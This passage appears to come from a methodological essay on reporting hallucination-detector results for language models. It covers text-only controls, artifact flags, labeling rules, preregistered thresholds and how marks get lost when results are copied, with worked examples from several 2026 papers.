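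A detector labeled "below control" may still be using the cue. The detector based on token probabilities gets an AUROC of 0.87 on HaluEval, and a method that picked up length imperfectly could score the same. SAPLMA can be using the cue only slightly, since its 0.54 is close to chance. Such a detector may also still be useful, because hidden states that score below a text baseline can contain information that the baseline lacks.

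Flagged scores also distort averages. Over all six benchmarks, DRIFT averages 0.69 and SAPLMA 0.62. Without HaluEval, the averages are 0.64 and 0.63, so nearly all of DRIFT's lead comes from its flagged HaluEval score. Anyone who leaves out a flagged score should leave out that benchmark for every detector in the comparison, so that the averages cover the same benchmarks.

### What a flag means

A flag means that nobody has shown the score to be more than an artifact, so the detector may still have an internal signal.

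On HaluEval, TxTemb scores 0.98, so a detector can beat it by at most 0.02. Even a detector that checked every fact and never made a mistake would score 1.00 and get a flag, as CAA did. With a margin of 0.05, no detector can pass on any benchmark where the control scores 0.95 or more. Because every detector gets a flag on such a benchmark, the flag doesn't show whether a detector is measuring length, checking facts or doing some of each.

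Hussain and Kantarcioglu define the dagger in their main table as "artifact detected", but in the appendix they describe a small gap as the sign of a potential artifact. The appendix wording is right, because showing that a detector relies on an artifact takes evidence of what it responds to, such as a score well below chance on cue-reversed pairs. Their claim that the gaps on TruthfulQA confirm a real internal signal is also too strong, because the detector may be picking up wording that TxTemb misses.

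### What a report needs

These cases suggest what a paper should state for each benchmark on which it reports a detector's AUROC:

- Who wrote the correct and the hallucinated answers, whether the probed model was one of the writers, and exactly what text the prompt contained.
- How each answer got its label, including what happened to refusals and vague answers.
- Which text-only control the researchers ran, what features it used, and whether it had access to the question and the source passage as well as the answer.
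- The detector's score, the control's score and the gap on the same test answers, with an interval for the gap.
- The rule for flagging, when the researchers fixed it, and what it does with scores below the control or with no control at all.
- Which flagged scores the averages, rankings and "best" rows leave out.

The second item matters because answers move between classes when the labeling rule changes. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) instructs its judge to count an answer as a hallucination only if the reference explicitly contradicts it, and to put a vague wrong answer in the other class. Other papers count any wrong answer as a hallucination. If vague answers tend to be long, the AUROC of answer length will differ between the two rules on the same set of answers. Relabeling had a similar effect in *The Illusion of Progress*.

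The third item matters because a control that uses only the answer would miss the question-side shortcuts described in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction*. Fixing the rule in advance prevents researchers from choosing a control after seeing the results. For example, whether SAPLMA is flagged on TruthfulQA depends on whether the control is TxTemb or the six features that Namjoo and colleagues used, so a researcher who ran both could report the more favorable one.

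### Papers that already do some of this

The closest thing to an official checklist is Chen and colleagues' list of the properties that a hallucination-detection benchmark should have. They find that no existing benchmark has them all. The list is meant for people who build benchmarks, and researchers who report a detector's score on an existing benchmark need different guidance.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) has the most complete treatment of controls. Kazei trained probes on the hidden state just before a small model starts its reply and compared each probe with four baselines that use only the prompt. The weakest baseline uses the words of the question, and the strongest also uses the subject area and the expected difficulty. The main result for each probe is its margin over the best baseline, so a weak baseline can't be chosen for the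 comparison.

Kazei reports all the margins, including the negative one. The margin for predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly was 2.4 percentage points on all 784 questions and −2.5 on the obscure ones, both within the variation between folds. The margin for predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer was 7.4 points, about four times the variation between folds. For Llama 3.2 3B, the refusal margin was 2.2 points, which Kazei reports as within the noise.

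Kazei also marks a control that is too strong. One probe predicts whether a question concerns events after the model's training data ends, and for this task the difficulty category is the label itself. A baseline with that category scores 100%, above the probe's 98.2%. Kazei marks the 100% with a dagger, notes that it is a tautology, and leaves it out of the comparison. The best fair baseline trails the probe by 3.0 points. Kazei also warns that each probe is the best of 29 layers while the baseline is the best of only four, so a margin of a point or two can arise without any signal.

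Kazei also checked the labels. Qwen3-1.7B had graded its own answers, and a second model with web search regraded all 784. The two agreed with a kappa of 0.78, and the probes still scored higher than the word-based baseline under the second set of labels.

The best example of a rule fixed in advance comes from outside hallucination detection. *Before the Choice* (2026) tests whether a probe can predict a language model's choice before the model makes it. The preregistered hypothesis required the probe to beat all four baselines. On 293 pairs of test cases, the probe got 2.0% right, where chance is about 2.8%, and a baseline that used the text and an observed choice got 19.5%. The probe beat only one of the four baselines, and the paper reports the verdict as "NOT MET". It also reports how many of the 4,800 generated cases were dropped for each reason, and shows that the remaining sample met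 a minimum size set beforehand. Without that minimum, a reader could attribute the failure to too little data.

*The First Token Knows* resamples questions to test whether its confidence score beats each rival by more than chance would explain. The score beats the simplest surface-form baseline for all six combinations of model and dataset, but beats a measure of agreement in meaning for only three. The paper reports the failures in the same table as the successes. The table gives *p*-values, which don't show how large the differences are. A confidence interval for each difference would show both its size and whether it is statistically significant.

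The report should also disclose choices made on the test data, because they can create part of a gap. *Grounding Probes* discloses that its best result comes from a test set on which the researchers had scored about 944 configurations. To estimate how much this selection raised the AUROC, they repeatedly chose the best settings on one random half of the test set and scored them on the other half. The estimated increase was about 0.002, which is negligible next to the gaps they report. They also released the score for every answer, so anyone can add a control later. Their length-only figures are in the text but would have been easier to find as a row in the main table.

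*OpenHalDet* (Li et al.) clearly documents who wrote the answers and how they were labeled. The benchmark lacks a text-only control, but adding one would take little work because all the detectors already share one set of saved answers.

A report should also state which artifact a control could have detected. The detectors in *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, were trained on errors that one language model had inserted. Their F1 scores changed little, generally by 0.05 or less, when two other models inserted the errors. This is good evidence against a cue specific to the first model, but all three models followed the same procedure, so the control would miss a cue that comes from machine insertion itself. In a more direct test on 1,161 real reviews, the best detector found all 20 real hallucinations but wrongly flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews,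 about 250. *HalluPeer* reports both figures, since the detection rate alone would be badly misleading.

### Marks that survive copying

The dagger means different things in different papers. In *PARALLAX* it marks a detector that may rely on an artifact, and in Kazei's paper it marks an unfair baseline. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) it marks a detector that also received the full profiles of the scientists in the questions. That detector has an AUROC of 0.987, while those without the profiles reach at most 0.657, and the paper warns against treating this as a like-for-like comparison.

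A few words in the table flag a result more clearly than a symbol does. In one row, Namjoo and colleagues report an apparently excellent audit score of 0.485 on a subset of TruthfulQA. They label that row "post-selected; not an independent check" because the subset contains only pairs that had already passed their cleaning.

Symbols can also get lost when other sites copy the results. The leaderboard site Wizwand's page for *PARALLAX* lists the highest score in the paper's table for each of the six collections. Four of these scores have a dagger in the paper, including the perfect scores on HaluEval and MedHallu, but the site omits the daggers. None of the six is the score that Hussain and Kantarcioglu list as the best artifact-free result. Authors can't control what other sites copy, but they can publish a data file that puts each score in the same row as the control's score, the gap and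 a written verdict.
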